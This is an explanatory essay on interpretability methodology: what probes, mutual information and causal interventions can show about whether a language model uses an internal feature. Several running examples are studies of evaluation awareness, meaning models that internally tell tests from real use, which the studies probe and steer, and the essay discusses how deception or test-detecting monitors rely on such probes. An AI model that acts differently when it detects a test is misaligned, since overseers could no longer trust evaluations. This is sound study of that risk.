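# When statistical dependence inside a model shows what the model uses

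## What does it mean to say that a model uses a feature?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In a large language model, these numbers often differ in a regular way between true and false statements, or between a safety test and an ordinary conversation, and a simple classifier can learn to detect the difference. The classifier finds a statistical dependence, which means that the numbers vary together with some property of the text. Saying that the model relies on that property is a further claim about causes, and the dependence can hold whether or not that claim is true.

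Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, asked whether six openly available models distinguish tests from ordinary use, a capacity called evaluation awareness. They used sixteen pairs of short prompts, one like "You are talking to a real user:" and one like "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer of a model, they subtracted the internal numbers for the second prompt in each pair from those for the first and averaged the sixteen differences. This average is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its own numbers lie along it. They scored real conversations from a collection called WildChat and test prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, at the best layer, a randomly drawn conversation outscored a randomly drawn test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

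Something inside these models differs between tests and conversations. Do the models act on this difference? They rarely mentioned being tested. A second model, serving as judge, found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the score did not predict which answers would be the exceptions. Yet three of the models mentioned testing more often when the researchers pushed the internal numbers towards the "test" end of the direction. These findings are compatible, but explaining how requires some vocabulary.

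### The network as a causal graph

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update for every token position from the vector at that position and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the position's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes during a forward pass.

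Here, a feature is a direction or subspace of the activations, whether or not it matches a human concept. Its value on a prompt is the part of the activation that lies along it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, and the direction that Heidari and colleagues computed is a very simple probe. Probes are easy to train, and one property can yield many directions. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 probes for a single model, one for each of 80 layers from each of six training sets, and kept the best from each set. Researchers therefore have to choose which direction to call a model's test feature.

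Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits the network in two at a chosen activation. The layers below compute the activation from the input, and the layers above compute the output from the activation. If the activation belongs to one token position, the split is incomplete, since other positions carry information past it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the same idea as equations for a small network, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), and treats them as the causal graph X → H₁ → H₂ → Y. Only the input X varies from outside, and its value determines all the others.

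An intervention overrides one of these equations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the basic kind, written do(x), as replacing a variable's mechanism with a constant. The experimenter, rather than the variable's usual causes, determines its value, and the network recomputes everything downstream. Geiger and colleagues point out that neural networks are unusual in allowing this. A researcher can measure and overwrite any number in a network exactly, but nobody can set a single variable in the weather or an economy and leave the rest alone. Given this access, the difficulty is in choosing what to set, and to which value, and in interpreting the result.

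### Information, with coins

The entropy of a variable is the average surprise on learning its value, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its outcome is mostly predictable.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight and misreports the result one time in ten. The listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with 0.47, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. The coin also carries 0.53 bits about the report. Because of this symmetry, which Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models*, mutual information can't show that the coin caused the report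 rather than the reverse. In the opening case, the mutual information between a prompt's score and the judge's rating of the answer stayed below 0.04 nats, or 0.06 bits (a nat is the same quantity with natural logarithms), and directions chosen at random gave about as much.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the mutual information of X and Y when Z is already known. It can be smaller or larger than the unconditional mutual information, I(X;Y). If someone flips a fair coin and writes the result on two slips of paper, the slips share 1 bit. They share no further information for a person who saw the coin, because their dependence came entirely from a common cause, which statisticians call confounding. If someone instead flips two fair coins separately and writes down only whether they match, the note alone gives no information about the first coin, but it gives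 1 bit to a person who has seen the second.

### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose half the prompts in a set are multiple-choice questions. A feature F is active on 90% of the multiple-choice prompts and 10% of the others. The model also gives one-letter answers to 90% of the multiple-choice prompts and 10% of the others, but the computation that produces them doesn't involve F, and within each kind of prompt, F and the form of the answer are independent. The model gives a one-letter answer on 82% of the prompts where F is active (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and on 18% of the rest. F and the form of the answer therefore have 0.32 bits of mutual information, and F predicts the form of the answer fairly well.

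Next, a researcher sets F to active on every prompt. Half of the prompts are still multiple-choice questions, and the model gives a one-letter answer to half of the prompts. The share is also one half when F is set to inactive. P(y|x) is therefore 0.82, while P(y|do(x)) is 0.50. If the model had computed the form of its answer from F alone, setting F would have reproduced the full observed gap. Observations of F and the answer are the same in both cases, so only the intervention distinguishes them.

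*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a framework for auditing benchmarks, states the general proposition that a readout can recover a state of the world from a network's activations even if intervening on that state would not change the distribution of the network's outputs. For a language model, intervening on the state of the world would mean rewriting the prompt, for example by turning a test into an ordinary request. This would alter everything the model computes from the text, so a changed answer would not point to any particular feature, and testing whether the model uses a feature requires setting that feature directly.

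### Four claims in one sentence

"The model represents X" may mean any of the following.

- Presence: the feature varies with X, so the activations carry information about X.
- Control: setting the feature can change the output.
- Use: the feature's natural variation, on stated prompts, changes the output through the model's own computation.
- Meaning: the feature stands for X, and not for something else that accompanies X in the data.

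Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability*, a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, that on the loosest notion of representation any non-constant function of the input represents the input, much as a heart rate represents excitement. Information can also be present in a format that a given kind of readout cannot recover. The signals that leave the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but no linear readout can recover it from them. Researchers call a property decodable when a stated kind of probe can read it. This requires more than the information being present, but it still concerns only what an outsider could extract.

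Showing that a feature controls the output requires an intervention, but a feature can have this control without ever affecting the output in ordinary operation. Suppose that a feature ranges from 0 to 3 on real prompts and that a later layer responds to it only above 10. Setting the feature to 12 changes the output, even though none of the values it takes on real prompts do. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for units, directions or subcircuits that are inactive on natural activations and influence behaviour only under intervention.

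An intervention can control a model's output even when it differs greatly from what happens in the model's natural operation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered two models by adding a chosen direction to their activations during a run. Using prompts whose worked examples had been scrambled, they tried to make a Qwen model put present-tense verbs into the past and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Steering produced 54% (Qwen) and 82% (Llama) of the effect of copying in the activations from an intact prompt at all remaining layers. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the median natural difference between the activations on the intact and scrambled prompts. Vectors of natural length had almost no effect.

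The same paper also gives convincing evidence that a model uses a feature. Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, the researchers changed its internal value but left the visible text alone. They kept the change to a natural size by using the average difference between activations for the bit's two values. If the model computes from this internal value, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for comparable edits in other directions. When the researchers kept the edit and swapped the next move, the predicted state changed to match, so the edit had not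 simply pushed the model towards one answer. The experiment is convincing largely because a known rule determines what should happen next, whereas no such rule exists for a model that has registered that it is being tested.

How accurately a probe decodes a feature from a model's activations doesn't establish whether the model uses the feature there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens that cover the objects changes the answer, although a probe recovers little of the count from them. In the final layer, a probe recovers the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing them no longer affects the answer.

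Saying that a model uses a feature is a fairly modest claim. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance, which is established when changing the component changes the model's behaviour, from its causal role, the operation it performs. The same effect can fit several roles. Its size can also be a misleading measure of the component's contribution, because the rest of the network responds to the change. For example, after researchers disable an attention head (a component that moves information between token positions), later components sometimes partly compensate.

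People usually care about what a feature means, and none of the other claims establishes that. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested a standard test-detecting probe on prompts that were formatted like a benchmark but had the context of ordinary deployment. The probe classified more than 94% of them as tests at every layer examined, and it missed casually worded evaluations. A model could use the feature behind such a probe, but it would then be responding to format, and it would be false to say that it behaves differently because it represents the prompt as a test.

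Harding argues that a feature can stand for a property only if it can also misrepresent that property. Suppose a real user sends a request that looks like a benchmark item, and the feature takes its "test" value. This is an error if the feature stands for being tested, but correct if it stands for benchmark format. We cannot tell from correlations which reading is right. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a brain area that responds to faces. Suppose it responds equally to electrical outlets that resemble faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area represents "face or outlet", and responding to an outlet is a mistake only given some view of what the area is for.

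Philosophers disagree about how many of these claims the word "represents" should cover. Yetman requires, among other things, that a representation of a property play a causal role in robust behaviour related to that property. Harding also requires that the model use the representation, while Baker and colleagues accept the looser notions as legitimate for other kinds of research. We can leave the definition to them as long as it is clear which claim is being made.

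### Association, intervention, counterfactual

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about the inside of a model into three levels by the kind of question they answer. It takes the levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates them with refusal, when a model declines a harmful request.

| Level | Question about refusal | What the evidence licenses | What it does not license |
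|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations with a fixed value change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks. |
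| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, which change of activation would have led to refusal? | In this forward pass, that change would have caused refusal. | The same holds for other prompts. |

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. Showing that a feature is present requires an association. Showing control or use requires an intervention, and the two differ in which values and prompts count. Meaning is not a separate level, because evidence of the right kind can still fit several hypotheses about what a feature means. Joshi and colleagues note that if the honest answers in a data set are also the formal ones, a feature that separates them from the other answers could be labeled either "honesty" or "formality". Choosing between the labels would require data in which honesty and formality vary separately.

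They also hold that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable in practice, since one would have to know what to hold fixed. This seems too strict for activations. In Asiaee's account, the prompt is the only outside variable, and the researcher has it. Rerunning the prompt with one activation changed (and with the same random draws, if the model samples its answer) gives exactly what the network would have computed. The warning is stronger for questions about concepts. "Would the model have lied if it had not thought this was a test?" does not specify which activation to change, and several edits that express the question equally well might give different answers.

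Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. For a probe, the estimand is decodability. If the question is whether the model acts on what the probe reads, the estimand is the effect of changing the feature. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The share was 53.5%, or 47% if conventional phrasing is excused. Language models coded the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. The study assessed how the claims were worded, not whether the findings were sound.

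### What a claim of use has to name

The estimand for use can be written as an average:

U = E[ d( Y(x), Y(x, do(F = f′)) ) ]

Here x is a prompt from a stated set, Y(x) is the model's ordinary output, f′ is an alternative value of the feature F, and d measures how far the two outputs differ. If f′ ranges over values that F naturally takes on those prompts, and U is above zero, the model uses F on those prompts. Asiaee writes evaluations of this kind as the mean of a bounded score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. The claim has no definite truth value unless the score and both distributions are specified.

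Whether a model uses a feature can depend on the prompts. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat until its task becomes climbing out. Similarly, a feature may affect a model's answers to questions about its own conduct but have no effect on its arithmetic. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would give a weak effect, which would be wrong for each.

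The output measure determines which effects can be detected. The judge in the opening case rated only how far an answer showed awareness of a test, so a model that became more honest under test without remarking on it would have scored zero. Asiaee shows that even two measures meant to track the same thing can give different results. Under severe interventions, a simplified version of a digit-recognising network matched the original with a fidelity of 0.67 when the score was disagreement between predictions, and 0.58 when it was a distance between probability distributions. The uncertainty ranges did not overlap. Under mild interventions, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

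The alternative value is the easiest choice to leave unstated. Suppose a feature has the value 2 on tests and 1 on ordinary prompts, and the model's answer changes only when the value falls below 0.5. Setting the feature to zero, a common way of "removing" it, changes every answer, but setting it to 1, its value on ordinary prompts, changes none. The first result shows that the feature can control the answer, and the second shows that the difference in this feature between tests and ordinary prompts does not affect the answer. Asiaee's experiments contain a milder version of the problem. One simplified network agreed with its original in 99% of trials when each internal value had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped for its value on another image, and in 69% when the chance was one in two.

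For the models in the opening case, a claim of use might be that, on MASK prompts, moving the feature from its current value to one it has on comparable ordinary requests changes how often the model lies. Heidari and colleagues added a vector that, at full strength, was as long as the average activation, and measured how often the models talked about being tested. Their result shows that adding the vector controls that kind of talk, but it doesn't test the claim about lying.

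## What does a successful probe establish?

When a probe reads a property from a layer with 99% accuracy, the layer's activations must carry information about that property. The accuracy doesn't show that the model computed the property in order to use it. The prompt carried the same information before the model computed anything, and a sufficiently powerful probe can compute the property itself.

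### A layer cannot add information

Call the property Z, the prompt X and the activations of one layer A. The network computes A from X and nothing else, so anyone who has the prompt learns nothing further about Z from the activations: I(Z;A|X) = 0. We can add up the information that the prompt and the activations jointly carry about Z in either order:

I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

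The term I(Z;A|X) is zero, and I(Z;X|A), like any mutual information, can't be negative. Therefore I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z;X). This is the data processing inequality, which means that processing can lose information about a property but can't create any.

The inequality holds even when the model uses facts it learned in training. For example, a later layer may well separate capitals from other cities, although a prompt that mentions Canberra doesn't say that it is a capital. The model's knowledge of capitals is in its weights, which are the same for every prompt and so can't distinguish one prompt from another. The weights determine only how the network transforms the information in the prompt.

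Often a layer doesn't lose any information either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence. They assumed that no two sentences receive the same vectors. One can then recover the sentence from its vectors, so the inequality applies in both directions and the two amounts of information are equal. The assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, which makes an exact collision extremely unlikely (if we ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer). We therefore know without an experiment that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

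The argument would hold even if BERT had learned nothing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports that probes recover significant information even from models with randomised weights.

What a probe contributes is a lower bound. If the probe assigns probability q(z|a) to each possible value of the property, then

I(Z;A) ≥ H(Z) − E[ −log₂ q(z|a) ]

where the last term is the probe's average surprise at the true value. The bound is tight only if the probe's probabilities are the correct ones. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to read each word's part of speech in eleven languages. In English, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so those vectors carry at least 3.38 bits. A probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, left 0.39 bits. In Basque the order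 was reversed, with 0.36 bits left for BERT and 0.29 for fastText. The true values can't have this order, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The reversal reflects how hard the probes found it to learn from a limited number of examples. Even with the best of 50 trained probes for each estimate, the experiment measured how easily a probe could extract the information.

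### Why direct estimates don't help

Calculating the mutual information between a network's input and a layer directly, without a probe, gives a useless answer for most networks. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that in a deterministic network whose activation functions always increase, such as tanh, this quantity is infinite if the input is continuous and constant if the input is discrete. A continuous input has unlimited decimal places, each carrying about 3.3 bits, and the layer preserves all of that information. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) gives the exact condition, which is that the activation functions either are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch and squeeze distances only within fixed limits, or have a continuous and strictly positive derivative.

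Language models have discrete inputs, so the mutual information between prompts and activations is constant as long as different prompts produce different activations. For 1,000 equally likely prompts, it is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, at every layer and for any weights. Likewise, if half of the prompts are tests, every layer that keeps the prompts distinct has exactly 1 bit of information about whether a prompt is a test.

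Researchers have obtained more varied estimates by rounding the activations into bins or adding noise to them, but these estimates depend on the choice of bins or noise. Suppose four equally likely prompts give a unit the values 0.12, 0.23, 0.81 and 0.94. With bins of width 1, all four values fall in the same bin and the estimate is 0 bits. With bins of width 0.5 it is 1 bit, and with bins of width 0.1 it is 2 bits. If we multiplied the unit's values by ten and divided the weights applied to them by ten, the network would compute the same outputs, but the estimate with bins of width 1 would rise from 0 bits to 2.

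*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes the same effect for clusters of activations, where the estimate falls close to zero once the bins are wider than the gaps between the clusters. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) objects that the bins and the noise aren't part of the network, and concludes that the resulting values reflect the estimator and the data set more than the mutual information. The values still describe how the activations are spread out in space.

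Some networks avoid the problem because their activations take only a few values. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recommends studying such low-precision networks, where the mutual information is nontrivial and can be computed exactly. Even there, the number of samples soon limits how much entropy one can measure. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) drew 1,000 random vectors of zeros and ones and estimated their entropy by counting. As the number of dimensions grew, the estimate levelled off at log₂ 1,000, the highest value that counting 1,000 samples can give. It began to fall short of the true entropy at about eight dimensions, whereas the residual stream of a large language model has thousands.

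### Random labels

If the information is there in any case, it still matters how much the probe has to do to extract it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to find out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used probes to read each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, an older language model. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag the same in every sentence. These tags have no basis in English, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

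A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe did nearly as well on meaningless labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed the real accuracy (97.2%) but cut the control accuracy to 80.6%. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from giving probes easier access to the word's identity.

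Pimentel and colleagues disagree with this approach. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to penalise a probe for it, and that the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the tightest bound on mutual information. They are right about mutual information, but by their own proof, we learn nothing about the model from measuring it that we couldn't have learned from the sentence. If we want to know how accessible the information is, we have to limit the probe somehow, and they end their paper by calling for a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

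Control tasks are also hard to extend to the properties that matter for safety. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Control tasks rely on the same words appearing in the training and test data, and whole prompts generally don't recur. No probe can predict a random label for a prompt outside its training data, so every probe would score at chance on the control, and selectivity would just be accuracy above chance. For a probe that detects tests or lies, it is more informative to vary the property separately from the prompts' format and topic.

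Even a selective probe may read information that the model doesn't need for its task. Belinkov describes experiments in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property couldn't help with the task, but probes still learned to predict it from the models' activations.

### Information that a given reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a definition of the kind that Pimentel and colleagues wanted. It starts with a family V of predictors, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(Z|A) be the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve when predicting Z from A, and H_V(Z) the lowest it can achieve without A. The usable information is the difference:

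I_V(A→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|A)

If the family contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, the two can differ. The paper's example is intercepted messages in code. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about the plans from them. Decrypting the messages creates usable information without adding mutual information.

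The same thing happens inside a network. Take two units whose values are +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let Z be whether they have the same sign. Together the units carry 1 bit about Z. A linear probe extracts 0 bits, since no weighted sum of the two values predicts whether they match better than always assigning a 50% probability. If the next layer multiplies the two values, a linear probe on the product extracts the full bit. As *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, the new feature creates no information but makes existing information more usable. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) derives a similar measure from how much an observer with limited data would learn, and processing can increase that measure too.

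Probe accuracy often rises from one layer to the next even though mutual information can't, and usable information explains why. But a probe score is relative to the researcher's probe, while a claim about use concerns the rest of the network, which may ignore what a linear probe finds and respond to what it misses. Choosing a family of probes that resembles the later layers would narrow this gap but not close it, because usable information depends on the best predictor in the family. It measures what the later layers could extract if they had the right weights, which may differ from what they extract with the weights they have.

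The choice of probe can also affect whether a study finds anything. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained a probe on all 4,096 dimensions of the activations in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text. The probe reached ceiling accuracy in every layer, so its results didn't indicate where the information mattered. Interventions along one axis had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that axis was perfectly accurate at layer 5, but it was also informative across layers 0 to 15, so its results alone couldn't have singled out layer 5.

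### When decodability and causal effect come apart

The arguments so far show that a decodable property could go unused. To check whether this happens, researchers in several experiments have trained probes and then intervened on the same networks.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know which of the brackets still open was opened last, which the researchers call the top of the stack. They probed for this, for the depth (the number of brackets currently open), and for the distance between pairs of brackets in the tree that describes the nesting. A probe identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. Probes also recovered depth and distance,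 but less accurately, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 between predicted and true values.

They then removed the directions that the depth and distance probes found. Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing an eight-dimensional distance subspace lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 48.5. For the top of the stack, they blocked attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 when they blocked a random link.

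This is strong evidence that the models rely on attention to the matching bracket. The evidence that they don't use depth and distance is weaker, because the interventions were of different kinds. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream, as they had done with depth and distance, the effect was again much smaller than that of blocking attention. The probes read the output of the final layer, after attention has already retrieved the bracket. Another test removed the probes' directions from the "query" and "key" vectors, which an attention head compares to determine how much one position attends to another. This lowered the attention on the correct bracket by between 0.78 and 0.89, from a normal level of about 0.98. So directions that seemed unused when deleted from the residual stream did contribute to the computation of attention.

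*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many of the task's variables from the network's two internal states. Deleting the directions the probes used had about as much effect as deleting random ones, and far less effect than intervening on a whole state.

The object-counting image models in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* also have a summary token, from which they read the final answer. In the middle layers, a probe recovers the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the token doesn't change the answer until the last few layers. The object tokens, as we have seen, show the reverse pattern in the middle layers. In one test, the researchers replaced the token for a square in a one-object image with the token for the same square from a two-object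 image. The model then answered "two", although both tokens depicted a single square. One possible explanation is that attention is still collecting partial results from the object tokens at this stage. Consistent with this, replacements in images with three or four objects often moved the answer towards the right count without reaching it.

A probe can also find a direction that affects the output in the opposite way to what its label suggests. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences like "Anna and Tom went to lunch, and Tom passed the menu to", where the natural continuation is the name that has appeared only once. Early in training, the language model Pythia 160M prefers the repeated name. At its worst point, it favoured the correct name in only 31.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A plausible explanation was that the model detects the repetition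 at the second "Tom" and that this signal promotes the wrong name. A linear decoder found a direction there that separated repeated from new names. If the explanation was right, subtracting this direction should have improved the model's choices.

| Multiple of the direction subtracted | Correct name preferred | Average score of correct name minus repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | −0.753 |
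| 0.5 | 29.7% | −0.807 |
| 1 | 29.0% | −0.859 |
| 2 | 27.0% | −0.954 |
| 4 | 23.0% | −1.072 |

Accuracy fell at every step. Random directions, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels, changed little, so the decoded direction does influence the output. But something else at the same position causes the error. Replacing the entire activation there, across three layers, raised the score difference from −0.753 to +0.200, and random noise of the same length worked almost as well. Dahiya and Blondin traced much of the error to a group of 21 attention heads that copy names. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages from sentences without repetition improved the score difference by 0.804. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead. A probe could have decoded repetition perfectly without revealing the role of these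 heads. The decoder failed to identify the cause even though it was fitted on the same 300 prompts that Dahiya and Blondin used for the test, which should have helped it.

In larger models, similar decodability can go with very different degrees of control. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that link things to their categories, such as Paris to France or a dolphin to the cetaceans. They measured accuracy as how often these directions identified the right category from the activations. To test control, they subtracted the direction for the true category and added the one for another category. Given "Paris is part of", for example, they replaced the France direction with the Germany direction and counted a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

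| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: control | Qwen3 14B: accuracy | Qwen3 14B: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, Qwen3 14B had higher decoding accuracy than Llama 3.1 8B but less than a quarter of its rate of control, so ranking the two models by decodability alone would give the wrong order for control. In Llama, a mapping learned in one domain often still identified categories in another, but interventions based on it mostly failed there. Accuracy and control both passed basic checks. Shuffling the category labels reduced accuracy to below 0.02 in all four models tested, and random directions of the same length almost never changed Llama's answer.

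A low control score doesn't prove that Qwen doesn't use these directions. An intervention counts as a success only if it reverses the order of two answers, so a direction that shifts their probabilities without reversing the order scores zero. A high score doesn't prove that Qwen uses the directions either, because the researchers chose how strong to make the intervention and applied it at every layer.

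Decodability and the model's sensitivity can also change differently during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve linguistic concepts through the training of two Pythia models. At each of 19 checkpoints, they trained probes, with control tasks to correct for memorisation, and measured how concentrated the gradient of the training loss was in the directions the probes read. This gradient shows how the loss would respond to small changes in the activations. Decodability usually rose throughout training. The gradient's concentration often peaked early, and for some concepts, such as part of speech, it then fell while the probe's score did not. A gradient describes only very small changes, so it is a limited test of use, but the result shows that a high probe score late in training need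 not mean that the loss is then especially sensitive to what the probe reads.

### What a probe result licenses

A successful probe supports the claim that, on similar prompts, a probe of the same kind can recover at least that much information about the property from the same layer. That is enough for some purposes. A monitor that detects deception or testing has to be accurate on the prompts it will be used on, and it can be accurate whether or not the model uses the information the monitor relies on.

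A probe also suggests where to intervene. In experiments by Sakata and colleagues, directions from an ordinary linear classifier changed Llama's answer in the intended way 35% of the time, compared with 0.14% for the random directions used as a control for their own method. The 35% success rate is poor proof that the model uses the classifier's directions, but it makes them a very good first guess about where to intervene. Researchers can follow up by deleting the information the probe detects and measuring the change in behaviour, a method called amnesic probing.

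A failed probe establishes even less. A probe gives only a lower bound, so any amount of information could be present when it fails. If the probe had access to a whole layer, the argument of Pimentel and colleagues suggests that the information was almost certainly there, and that the probe was too simple or had too few examples to find it. For example, a linear probe would fail on the two units with matching signs, but a later layer could recover the information by multiplying them. If the probe had access to only one token, the rest of the information may have been at other positions. The model may also use an intermediate quantity for which the researcher has no label, as the object tokens in the counting models seem to show.

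Even proof that a feature carries no information about a property wouldn't show that the property has no effect on the feature. Suppose that half of all prompts are tests and half are in English, independently of each other, and that a feature is on when a prompt is both or neither, and off otherwise. Whether the feature is on or off, the chance that the prompt is a test is still 50%, so no probe could detect tests from that feature alone. But turning a test into an ordinary request in the same language would always flip the feature and change any behaviour that depends on it.

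## When can observation alone show what a model uses?

Observation alone can almost never show whether a language model uses a particular feature, though it can establish causes in other fields. Doctors learned that smoking causes lung cancer largely from records, since nobody could assign people to smoke for decades. They compared smokers with non-smokers who were alike in other respects. Interpretability researchers could similarly record a feature on many prompts and check whether the output differs between prompts that are otherwise alike. Statisticians know exactly what conditions this method requires, and a layer with only two parts is enough to show why they so rarely hold for a single feature.

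### A feature that predicts the output without affecting it

Suppose a layer holds a feature u and a remainder v, each either 0 or 1. Across prompts, v is equally likely to be 0 or 1, u matches v 90% of the time, and the output y copies v.

| u | v | Share of prompts | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 |

The output y is 1 on 90% of the prompts where u is 1, and on 10% of the prompts where u is 0. The mutual information between u and the output, I(u;y), is therefore 0.53 bits, as in the example of the misreported coin flip. A probe on u would predict the output well. But if a researcher sets u to 1 on every prompt, or to 0 on every prompt, v and the output don't change, and the output is still 1 half of the time.

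The records in the table are enough to work this out without setting anything. The probability of a whole row is P(v) P(u|v) P(y|u,v). An intervention on u replaces the factor P(u|v) with a constant and leaves the other two alone, so P(v,y|do(u)) = P(v) P(y|u,v). Adding up over the values of v gives the adjustment formula:

P(y|do(u)) = Σ_v P(v) P(y|u,v)

Forré and Mooij (2025), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, derive it for the same three-variable graph. The ordinary conditional probability is almost identical:

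P(y|u) = Σ_v P(v|u) P(y|u,v)

The two calculations differ only in how they weight the values of v. Among prompts where u happens to be 1, v is 1 in 90% of cases, so the conditional probability gives v = 1 a weight of 0.9. Setting u to 1 tells us nothing about v, so the adjustment formula gives each value of v its usual weight of one half. The formula requires only that setting u leaves v unchanged and that nothing outside the layer affects y, so it works whether v causes u or, as in a real layer, earlier layers compute both.

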